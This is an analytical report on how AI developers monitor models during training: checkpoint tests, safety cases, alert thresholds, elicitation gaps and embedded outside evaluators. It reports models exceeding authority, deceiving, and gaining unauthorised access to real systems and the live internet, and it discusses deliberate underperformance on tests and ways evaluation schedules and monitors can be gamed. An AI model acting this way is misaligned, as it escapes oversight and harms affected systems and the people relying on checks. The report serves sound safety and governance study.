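Most companies with a safety policy accept the principle of testing models during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features these policies share, and gives testing during training as an example. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* shows that OpenAI's old rule of evaluating models at every twofold increase in compute also applied during training runs.

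Testing at each doubling is less frequent than it sounds. In a 100-day run with constant computing power and unchanged algorithms, the last doubling runs from day 50 to day 100. If a model crosses a threshold just after the day-50 test, the developer finds out only when training is over. If the developer instead tested a checkpoint every two days, and the tests took one day, it could find out by day 53, after only 6% more training compute. This assumes the first test after the crossing detects it.

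The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, gives the clearest recent account of checkpoint testing (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic evaluated the model throughout training to see how abilities related to catastrophic risks developed. It tested several versions with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the final release candidate. But the card doesn't include the number of versions or the amount of training between them, so readers can't work out how long a dangerous ability could have gone unnoticed.

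Anthropic also checked whether the model had refused or deliberately underperformed in these tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary that quotes the system card, Anthropic had a model review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Dangerous capability tests therefore ran on unfinished models, though this doesn't show that they ran on a regular schedule.

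OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, reports that the company uses fixed evaluations to compare generations of models. Its recent evaluations cover misbehaviour such as getting around restrictions, misleading users and taking destructive actions. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI instead counts how often its monitors flag the model's behaviour and tracks the count from one training step to the next. The results help staff decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

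This takes fewer resources than running extra tests at every checkpoint, because the model already attempts tasks during training. But unlike a fixed test, the training tasks change, so a rise in flags may reflect harder or riskier tasks rather than a worse model. The flags also reflect what a model tends to do, and it may gain a dangerous skill without using it in a way that a monitor would flag.

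The shelved model GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, so it may lose only the later part of the training. If staff had tested checkpoints from that phase for the same problems, they might have seen the problems develop and gone back to a checkpoint from before they began.

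Outsiders would need more detail to judge how well any of this works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the 12 companies it studied a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion in this area would have scored only 39%.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which is stricter than testing during a run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings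 unplanned behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. They should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, after analysing whether this is safe. An alert system should page someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment.

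Under ordinary checkpoint testing, training continues unless a test finds a problem, so it also continues when a faulty test misses one. Requiring a safety case instead means that staff must show training is safe enough to continue, and the run stops if they lack the evidence. OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how its models behaved. This is close to what Shevlane and colleagues had recommended.

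Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a version of the idea in which outside auditors review a company's argument before it deploys a model. He objects that the review may come too late, since a company can create serious risks before deployment. A requirement that applies during training largely avoids that objection. His other objection, which also applies to OpenAI's proposal, is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He therefore expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgements under pressure to let work continue, and companies to carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

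This objection is strong for models that are already dangerous but weaker for a model well below every capability threshold. The developer of such a model can argue that it couldn't do the harm even if it tried, and can cite checkpoint scores as evidence, so safety cases might work best for the models that need them least. Zvi doesn't know whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. To work as a reassessment schedule, the rule would also have to specify when a run in progress needs a new case, for example after a set number of checkpoints.

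### How much a score moves by chance

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a checkpoint's score can rise even if the model hasn't improved. If a model has the same probability *p* of passing each of *n* tasks, and each attempt is independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in its score) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 tasks and a 50% pass rate, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If staff repeated the test many times, about 95% of the scores would fall between 40% and 60%. The difference between two checkpoints varies more, because both scores contain error. Its standard error is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, so a checkpoint that is just as capable as the last would still score at least 10 points higher about 8% of the time.

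More attempts reduce the error, but slowly. Halving it to 2.5 points takes 400 attempts, and getting it down to 1 point takes 2,500.

Developers can get the extra attempts by adding new tasks or repeating the old ones. Suppose the model passes half of the 100 tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The chance variation from one run to the next is then 4 points, and averaging four runs cuts it to 2. Repeating tasks is enough for comparing checkpoints, because every checkpoint is tested on the same tasks. But if staff want to know how good the model is at hacking in general, the choice of tasks adds about 3 points of error, which repeats can't remove. Four runs of the same 100 tasks leave a total error of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, compared with 2.5 for one run of 400 different tasks. New tasks are more useful when a developer compares a score with a fixed alert level, although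 they take people time to write.

Low scores need careful interpretation because a model can score zero and still have the ability being tested. A model that succeeds at a difficult attack 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 attempts in a row.

### Five false alarms in every run

Repeated testing also increases the number of false alarms. Suppose a developer runs ten tests on each of 50 checkpoints, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The developer should expect five false alarms across the 500 tests, even if the model never develops a dangerous capability. The chance of having none is less than 1%. After a few false alarms, staff may start to assume that the next one is false too.

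Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also delays real ones. In the example with 100 tasks and a 50% pass rate, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 62%. To expect only one false alarm in 20 training runs, the developer would have to raise it to about 69%. If the model's true pass rate then jumped to 65%, the model would usually still score below the threshold.

The table shows, for some alternatives, how many checkpoints the developer would have to test on average before getting an alert about that 15-point jump. The calculations assume that all the error is chance variation between runs and that the pass rate stays at 65% after the jump.

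| Rule for an alert | False alarms expected per training run | Checkpoints tested before an alert | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 62% | 5 | 1.3 | None |
| One score above 69% | 0.05 | 4.4 | None |
| Scores above 62% at two checkpoints in a row | 0.05 | 3.0 | None |
| A score above 62%, confirmed by an immediate repeat | 0.05 | 1.7 | About 1% |
| Four times as many attempts, with the line at 59% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 300% |

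Repeating a flagged test immediately looks like the best option, because it removes nearly all the false alarms and adds little delay. It also takes very little extra computing, since most tests never need repeating. Requiring flags at two checkpoints in a row is slower, but unlike an immediate repeat, it guards against the possibility that a checkpoint is unusually good at a task for reasons that disappear with a little more training. With two days between checkpoints, the slower rule adds less than three days on average, which is acceptable unless the model is close to a threshold.

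None of these rules helps if the mistake is in the test itself. A grader that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again, so someone should read the transcripts before treating a second alert as confirmation of the first.

Developers also have to choose what to compare each score with. If a model gains one point per checkpoint, no single step looks alarming, but the total gain over 50 checkpoints is 49 points. Comparing each checkpoint with the last fully assessed model solves this problem, as it did in Anthropic's old compute rule. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one still helps to spot sudden jumps.

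### What the tests cost

Much of the initial cost is engineering: writing the software that prepares each checkpoint, building the sandboxes and graders, and connecting the alerts to people who can act on them. Staff can reuse most of this work in later runs, but not indefinitely. OpenAI finds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Strong isolation is also expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

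The computing cost recurs at every checkpoint. Using the benchmark prices given earlier, suppose eight of the ten tests cost $200 each per run, roughly what the Cybench hacking exercises cost on GPT-4.5. The ninth costs $2,829, like the most expensive reported run of GAIA, and the tenth costs $9,500, like PaperBench. Testing one checkpoint then costs about $14,000, and testing 50 costs about $700,000, a little over a third of the cost of the $1.9 million biology trial. The tenth test accounts for two-thirds of the total. If the developer ran it only at every tenth checkpoint, the total would fall to about $270,000. Running all ten tests four times at every checkpoint would cost about $2.8 million, more than the trial.

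OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's behaviour during training adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between jobs. This estimate doesn't apply to checkpoint tests, because they cover only a sample of the model's relevant activity, while monitoring covers all of it.

Each alert also takes staff time. If two people spend two days on each one, five false alarms use 20 working days per run, while the rules with 0.05 false alarms use almost none. Lost training time could matter more. If every alert stopped the run for two days, five false alarms would add ten days to a 100-day run. After a capability alert, it seems reasonable to keep training while the test is immediately repeated, since one more day late in the run adds only about 1% to the training compute. An alert about a model escaping its sandbox should stop the run at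 once.

Checkpoint testing therefore takes fewer resources than frequent full assessments, but it doesn't replace them. Developers still need to run a full assessment after a confirmed alert, and the checkpoint scores may be too low if staff haven't worked hard on elicitation.

### Who can check the results

The schedule is very predictable to company staff, who know in advance at which training steps they will save and test a checkpoint. Outsiders usually don't know that a run has started, and they can't tell whether an alarm has gone off unless the company reports it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

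A reassessment schedule based on automated evaluations is fairly easy to game. A developer could choose tests on which its models improve slowly, set the alert level too high, or save its strongest training methods until after the last scheduled checkpoint. It could also train the model to do badly on the tests without removing the ability, which is the kind of superficial fix Shevlane and colleagues warn against. Gaming a compute interval requires manipulating an estimate, but here the developer can adjust several settings, and each choice can look technically reasonable.

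OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors could make this harder. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will get records of changes made during training but only selected checkpoints, so they may miss the one on which a score jumped. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will focus on monitoring and debugging training runs. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

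A complete record of checkpoint scores would help assessors more than a larger selection of them. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storing transcripts of agents' actions in a form that nobody can edit afterwards. A developer could store its checkpoint scores in the same way, along with the test settings, the alert levels and every repeated run. Even months later, an assessor could then see whether staff had skipped a checkpoint or repeated a test until the score fell below the alert level.

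## What checkpoint scores leave out

A developer who tests a checkpoint every two days should catch any dangerous capability within a few days of its appearance, if three assumptions hold. The suite (the set of tests run on each checkpoint) must cover the dangerous skill, the tests must bring it out, and the skill must appear during training.

Testing more often doesn't make any of these more likely to hold. Suppose each one holds 85% of the time, given that the ones before it hold. The suite then catches about 60% of crossings (0.85³ = 0.61), and the rest go undetected until the next full assessment. If full assessments start every six months and miss nothing, the average detection lag in days is

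0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 91 = 37

Testing every day would cut this average by about seven hours. If the suite caught 70% of crossings instead of 60%, the average would fall by nine days.

### Skills missing from the suite

Staff can write tests only for dangers they have thought of. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a highly capable model could find routes to harm that nobody anticipated. They also expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, but automated tests often measure one skill at a time. A model could stay below the alert levels for hacking, deception and long-term planning and still carry out an operation that needs some of each.

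The behaviour of AI agents in groups is a current example of what checkpoint scores leave out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, admitted afterwards that there was a lack of good approaches for understanding what agents are doing when many work together. If experts struggle to interpret such behaviour even after an incident, an automated test probably won't measure it reliably.

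When experts discover a new dangerous capability, they can write an automated test for it and run the test on old checkpoints to find out when the capability first appeared. The test helps with later models, but for the model in which the capability was discovered, it only shows how long the developer had missed it.

### How much elicitation changes a score

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and what it could achieve with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning, or with more computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that unless a claim about a model's capabilities explains how the testers elicited them, it describes only a test configuration.

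McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured one part of this gap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which studied inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. On five benchmarks, they gave six models larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the larger one.

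| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
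| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the command-line and software tests may be small partly because their usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and has a spread of ±11 points. The cybersecurity result is more worrying because all ten models the institute tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this unusually generous test didn't show the most they could do.

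Extra attempts helped too. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' final scores were 1.71 times their first-answer scores. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the answers was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. A hacker gets similar feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Someone trying to make a pathogen would find out much more slowly whether an attempt had worked, so this gain probably matters less in biology.

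McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple tools for every model and did not fine-tune any of them, so the full gap is probably larger. The earlier 20-fold gain on a cybersecurity benchmark also suggests this.

Using more computing per test also makes frequent testing more expensive. If every test in the earlier 50-checkpoint example used ten times as much computing, the cost could rise from $700,000 to $7 million, more than three times the cost of the biology trial.

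### Why a mid-training score is a lower bound

A checkpoint from the middle of training hasn't been through the rest of the run, which often includes the reinforcement learning that makes a model good at using tools and completing long tasks. A short round of instruction training doesn't make up for this, so the checkpoint's score is usually a lower bound on what the finished model will be able to do. The score can overstate the finished model's ability if later training weakens a skill or if the answers have leaked into the training data. It may also be too low because the model underperforms on tests it recognises.

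Some abilities emerge only after training has ended. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Tests on GPT-3's checkpoints would have missed this unless the testers had already known the technique. Only retesting models already in use can catch such abilities.

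### How a fixed allowance works and fails

The simplest way to deal with the elicitation gap is to lower the alert level by a fixed amount. Suppose a score of 60% with thorough elicitation means a model has reached a capability threshold, and that at the last full assessment, thorough elicitation raised the score by 12 percentage points compared with a simpler test. The developer would then set the alert level for the simpler test at 48%.

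This works as long as the gap stays at 12 points. But if the next model gains 23 points from thorough elicitation, which is near the upper end of the spread for FrontierMath, a checkpoint could score 47% on the quick test and 70% on the thorough one. It would be well past the threshold without triggering an alert.

An allowance based on the last model is also likely to be too small for the next. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets and that tests with a fixed budget may increasingly understate what they can do. The allowance is especially unreliable when the low-budget score is close to zero, because a model that runs out of tokens on every task might solve many of them with a larger budget.

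A developer can instead measure the gap again during training. If thorough elicitation takes ten times as much compute as the test run at every checkpoint, adding it at every tenth checkpoint doubles the compute used for testing. The developer should then base the alert level on a high estimate of the gap rather than the average.

A developer still has to decide how thorough its elicitation should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that promises to match its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers would have. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer, so some allowance for this is necessary even after careful testing.

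### When the suite becomes a target

When staff see a suite's results every day, they may start to shape the model around those results without meaning to. Suppose they try 20 versions of a training method, all of which produce equally capable models, and keep the one that scores lowest on a test of dangerous skills because it looks safest. If the standard error is 5 points, as in the earlier example, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 9 points too low on average, and the developer will believe the model is less capable than it is.

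Repeating the test would expose most of that error, but not a lasting change that lowers the score on these questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even developers who never train on the tests will favour training methods whose models pass them. They add that developers can train on the tests by accident if questions shared online end up in the training data.

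The pressure can also raise scores. Coding and science tests measure skills that customers pay for, so product teams have a reason to improve those scores. Models may then get better at the tests without becoming more dangerous, which causes false alarms. This is especially likely with public benchmarks.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some evaluations private and limiting their overlap with the training data. If a model does much better or worse on the daily suite than on equally difficult held-out tests, it has probably been optimized to get a certain score on the suite. With a pass rate near 50%, the scores need to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation if each set has 100 questions, or about 7 points if each has 400.

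Held-out tests also become less reliable with use. Each time staff adjust the training in response to a result, the private questions become a little more like the daily ones. A developer should therefore use held-out tests only a few times in each run and tell the training team only whether the score passed the alert level.

This is easier if a separate team runs the tests. Shevlane and colleagues propose an internal evaluation group that is independent of the teams building the models and reports directly to the company's leaders. Shah and colleagues similarly want the people who attack a model's safeguards to be separate from those who develop them, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. A separate team has less reason to want a particular score, but it still works for a company that wants to finish its training run.

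### Tests that cause harm

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, found signs that Claude might have accessed the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It later disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The models were running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse.

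Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic soon resumed its internal tests but paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In a separate test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so fixing the misconfiguration would not have prevented those actions.

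This risk adds up quickly with frequent testing. If one attempt in 10,000 leads to an escape and each round of tests includes 100 attempts, a single round has a 1% chance of an escape and 50 rounds have a 39% chance, assuming the attempts are independent. But a misconfiguration makes every round unsafe until somebody notices it. If that takes three months, a developer that tests weekly runs about 13 unsafe rounds, and one that tests every two days runs about 45.

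The developer can reduce the risk by running question-and-answer tests at every checkpoint and the riskier agent tests at only some. It should also check for unexpected internet connections after each round of tests rather than months later. If an accident stops the tests, training should stop or slow down too. Otherwise, if tests normally run every two days, a three-week pause in testing would skip ten rounds while the model kept improving.

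### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could check much of this if they could see a model during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

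Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

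Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluation partner on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. On the same day, more than 100 signatories set out their own conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it could fail to meet this condition if much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

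METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, comes closer to the pledge. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, has much more limited access and needs approval to publish. For capability testing, SecureBio seems to need the greater access, because Anthropic's quick biology tests can no longer show that the risk is low. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access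 after the review.

OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are narrower, but two of them address the weaknesses of checkpoint scores. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and do its own elicitation experiments, according to terms that Zvi quotes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they may not show whether its tests understate a model's skill in biology or hacking.

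Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluation teams and choose which employees they interview. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These are serious limits, though Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can explain them publicly. The pilots also last only weeks or months, but a company that trains models continuously needs evaluators all year.

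### Checkpoint tests against compute intervals

If compute grows ninefold a year, reassessing at every fourfold increase requires about 1.6 full assessments a year, and checkpoint tests add to that cost. Running the suite on 50 checkpoints, with thorough elicitation at every tenth, would cost about $1.4 million, roughly three-quarters as much as the biology trial.

Compute intervals are harder to game in one important way, because they require a full assessment once a model has improved enough in general, even if the test suite lacks the dangerous skill or fails to elicit it. They can still be gamed, since Anthropic estimated effective compute partly from automated tests, which can also become targets. If embedded evaluators held the private tests and could run them on any checkpoint, checkpoint testing might become harder to game than compute intervals. Neither company has announced such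 an arrangement so far.

Even company staff can't predict when a checkpoint alert will trigger a full assessment, but a compute interval gives them at least a rough date for booking specialists. It also guarantees another full assessment as long as measured effective compute keeps growing, while a faulty suite could go a whole year without an alert.

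## Using cheap evaluations to trigger full assessments

A compute interval can require a full assessment of a model that is far from a capability threshold. A two-stage design is meant to reserve full assessments for the models most likely to need them. The developer runs a cheap screening evaluation every month or even every week, and runs a full assessment only if the score reaches an alert level.

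Alerts on training checkpoints work the same way, but developers can also screen models after training. For example, a developer can screen a model that has been on sale for a year to find out whether new tools or prompts have made it more capable. The European Union's code of practice includes a similar arrangement. According to METR's comparison of safety policies, the code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at points that a company can define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things. The company must investigate further if the results warrant it. It must also complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, regardless of the results of the lighter tests.

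### Level, change and rate triggers

A level trigger requires a full assessment when the screening score passes a fixed value, such as 107 on an index that combines several tests. A change trigger requires one when the score has risen by a set amount since the last full assessment, and a rate trigger requires one when scores are rising faster than their past trend.

Suppose a model scored 95 at its last full assessment, and its developer's models usually improve by 1.25 points a month. A level trigger at 107 would require the next assessment after about ten months, while a change trigger of five points would require it after four. A rate trigger would not require one as long as progress stayed on trend. If a new training method raised the score from 95 to 101 in one month, the change and rate triggers would require an assessment immediately, but the level trigger would not.

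A level trigger concentrates assessments near the threshold, where they are most useful, but the developer has to know which score corresponds to the threshold. A change trigger doesn't require that knowledge, but it prompts assessments just as often when models are harmless as when they are nearly dangerous. Anthropic's old compute rule was a change trigger, since it used automated tests to show when effective compute had grown fourfold. A compute interval can therefore also be a two-stage design, in which the alert depends on how much a model has improved rather than how close it is to a threshold.

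Anthropic's test for doubled AI progress is the clearest example of a rate test. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect, and also with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, so a single unusually fast past generation can't raise the threshold. Progress has doubled if one year produces as much as two would have at the baseline rate, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

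Anthropic uses this test to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold, not when to test next, but a developer could use the same comparison to trigger a full assessment. The developer could drop Anthropic's condition that automation is a plausible cause, because faster progress brings every threshold closer regardless of the cause.

Rates take time to measure accurately. If two scores a month apart can each be wrong by half a point, the monthly rate calculated from them can be wrong by a full point, almost as much as the 1.25-point trend. Measuring over six months reduces that error to less than 0.2 points a month, but by then the acceleration has been under way for half a year. A rate trigger also doesn't help with a model that approaches a threshold at the usual pace. It is probably most useful as a signal that the developer should adjust the other triggers, by lowering its alert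 level or screening more often.

### Microsoft's framework

One of the more complete two-stage designs is in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's later document. Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Its screening stage, the "leading indicator assessment", doesn't test for these directly. It uses benchmarks in six general areas that Microsoft considers precursors to them:

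- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft believes general benchmarks are currently the most useful early sign of danger. It intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests improve. Until then, its screening will miss a dangerous skill that develops without a noticeable gain in any of the six areas.

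Microsoft staff screen a model during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment. They repeat the screening at least every six months to measure gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The rule covers any model subject to the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. It also covers existing models that Microsoft fine-tunes using more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

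Microsoft's benchmarks have to meet three conditions. The best models must typically score below 70% on a benchmark, so that there is room to measure improvement. It must test an advanced general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application such as predicting financial markets. And it needs enough questions to allow for random variation in a model's answers. The 70% limit is a sensible protection against saturation, but it means Microsoft has to keep replacing its benchmarks. An alert level set on one benchmark doesn't carry over to the next, so staff would have to run both on the same models for a while to work out the equivalent level.

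Any model with "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, which is close to a full one. Staff work on elicitation and involve outside experts where the risk justifies it. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability, although Microsoft hasn't yet set levels for loss of control or manipulation. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before deployment, and senior executives or their delegates make the final decision.

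The weakest part of the design is the step between the two stages. Microsoft's 2026 version gives no numerical alert level and doesn't define frontier capabilities. The February 2025 version defined them as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six areas, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. This was a change trigger with the whole industry as its baseline. Read literally, it would not have covered a model that only matched its strongest rival, even if the rival was already dangerous. For example, once OpenAI's Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, an equally capable Microsoft model would not have counted as a jump. The 2026 version no longer has this loophole, but outsiders now can't tell which scores lead to a deeper assessment.

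Microsoft also removed a fixed limit. In 2025 it promised to repeat deeper assessments at least every six months. Now it repeats them only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example because customers can fine-tune it. In its change log, Microsoft says it made this change to align with emerging industry standards. Screening still takes place every six months, but a model whose risk profile doesn't appear to change may never have another deeper assessment.

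### Triggers at other companies

Magic, which builds coding models, chose a single benchmark score as its trigger. According to the policy text that METR quotes, a model reaches the trigger if it scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. This suits a small company because it doesn't have to pay for expensive tests until its models are good enough to need them.

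The drawback is that a full assessment can't start right after the alert if the tests don't exist yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Magic's promise to halt development if the evaluations aren't ready when a model passes the limit. Anyone with access to a released model can check its LiveCodeBench score. But Magic can raise the limit with its board's approval, after input from outside advisers, if evidence emerges that stronger models are safe. A coding score is also a very indirect sign of whether a model could help with biological weapons, one of the risks Magic lists.

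G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitively below that threshold. If preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 studies the model in depth. This rule saves work for a company behind the frontier, because it uses full assessments that others have already done.

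However, two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in ways that matter, especially if a developer has trained one of them on specialist data. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are well below the frontier, therefore requires a company to confirm that it hasn't specially trained its models on biological data, as well as keeping them below conservative benchmark limits. If a model fails any of these checks, the stricter part of the framework applies.

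Google DeepMind's cheap evaluations are called "early warning evaluations". They have alert thresholds meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. Google DeepMind has also used changes in capability as a trigger. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, the company planned to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

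Since April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has also included Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks below the critical levels. A model that reaches one of these levels gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A graduated response like this could make a low alert level easier to accept, because the first alert would not have to lead to the most expensive tests.

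OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the results of the automated tests, or "scalable evaluations", call for deep dives. OpenAI also promises to bring in outside evaluators, when they are available and it is feasible, if it decides that a model needs deeper testing. A committee can order a deep dive because of something the scores don't capture, but it can also find reasons not to order one. If reaching the alert level made a deep dive compulsory, OpenAI would have to break its own rule to skip it.

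### Setting the alert level

The safety buffer formula for a calendar schedule also gives the alert level, with the months between screenings in place of those between full assessments. Let *L* be the screening score that corresponds to the threshold, *g* the growth in points a month, *S* the months between screenings, *D* the length of a full assessment in months, and *e* an allowance for noise. Then

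alert level = *L* − *g*(*S* + *D*) − *e*

Suppose the threshold is at 110 points and models improve by 1.25 points a month. The developer screens every month, a full assessment takes another month, and a score may be half a point too low. The alert level is then

110 − 1.25 × (1 + 1) − 0.5 = 110 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 107

In the worst case, a model scores just under 107 when its true level is 107.5, so it doesn't trigger a full assessment. By the next screening it has reached 108.75, and the full assessment begins. The assessors finish and make their decision a month later, just as the model reaches the threshold of 110.

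This leaves no time to build safeguards. If the developer needs two months to build them and keeps improving the model in the meantime, the alert level has to be another 2.5 points lower, at 104.5. Alternatively, the developer could stop improving the model as soon as it gets an alert, much as Magic promises to do if its tests aren't ready. The model would then gain nothing during the assessment, and the alert level could be 108.25. But a pause in training doesn't stop customers from finding better ways to use a model that is already on sale.

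Screening weekly instead of monthly would allow the alert level to rise by only about one point, to 107.9, because the full assessment would still take a month. With screening at Microsoft's six-month maximum, the alert level would have to be 100.75, more than nine points below the threshold. A deployed model probably improves more slowly than successive new models do, so the necessary margin could be smaller, but Microsoft doesn't say what margin it uses.

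### Missed crossings and needless assessments

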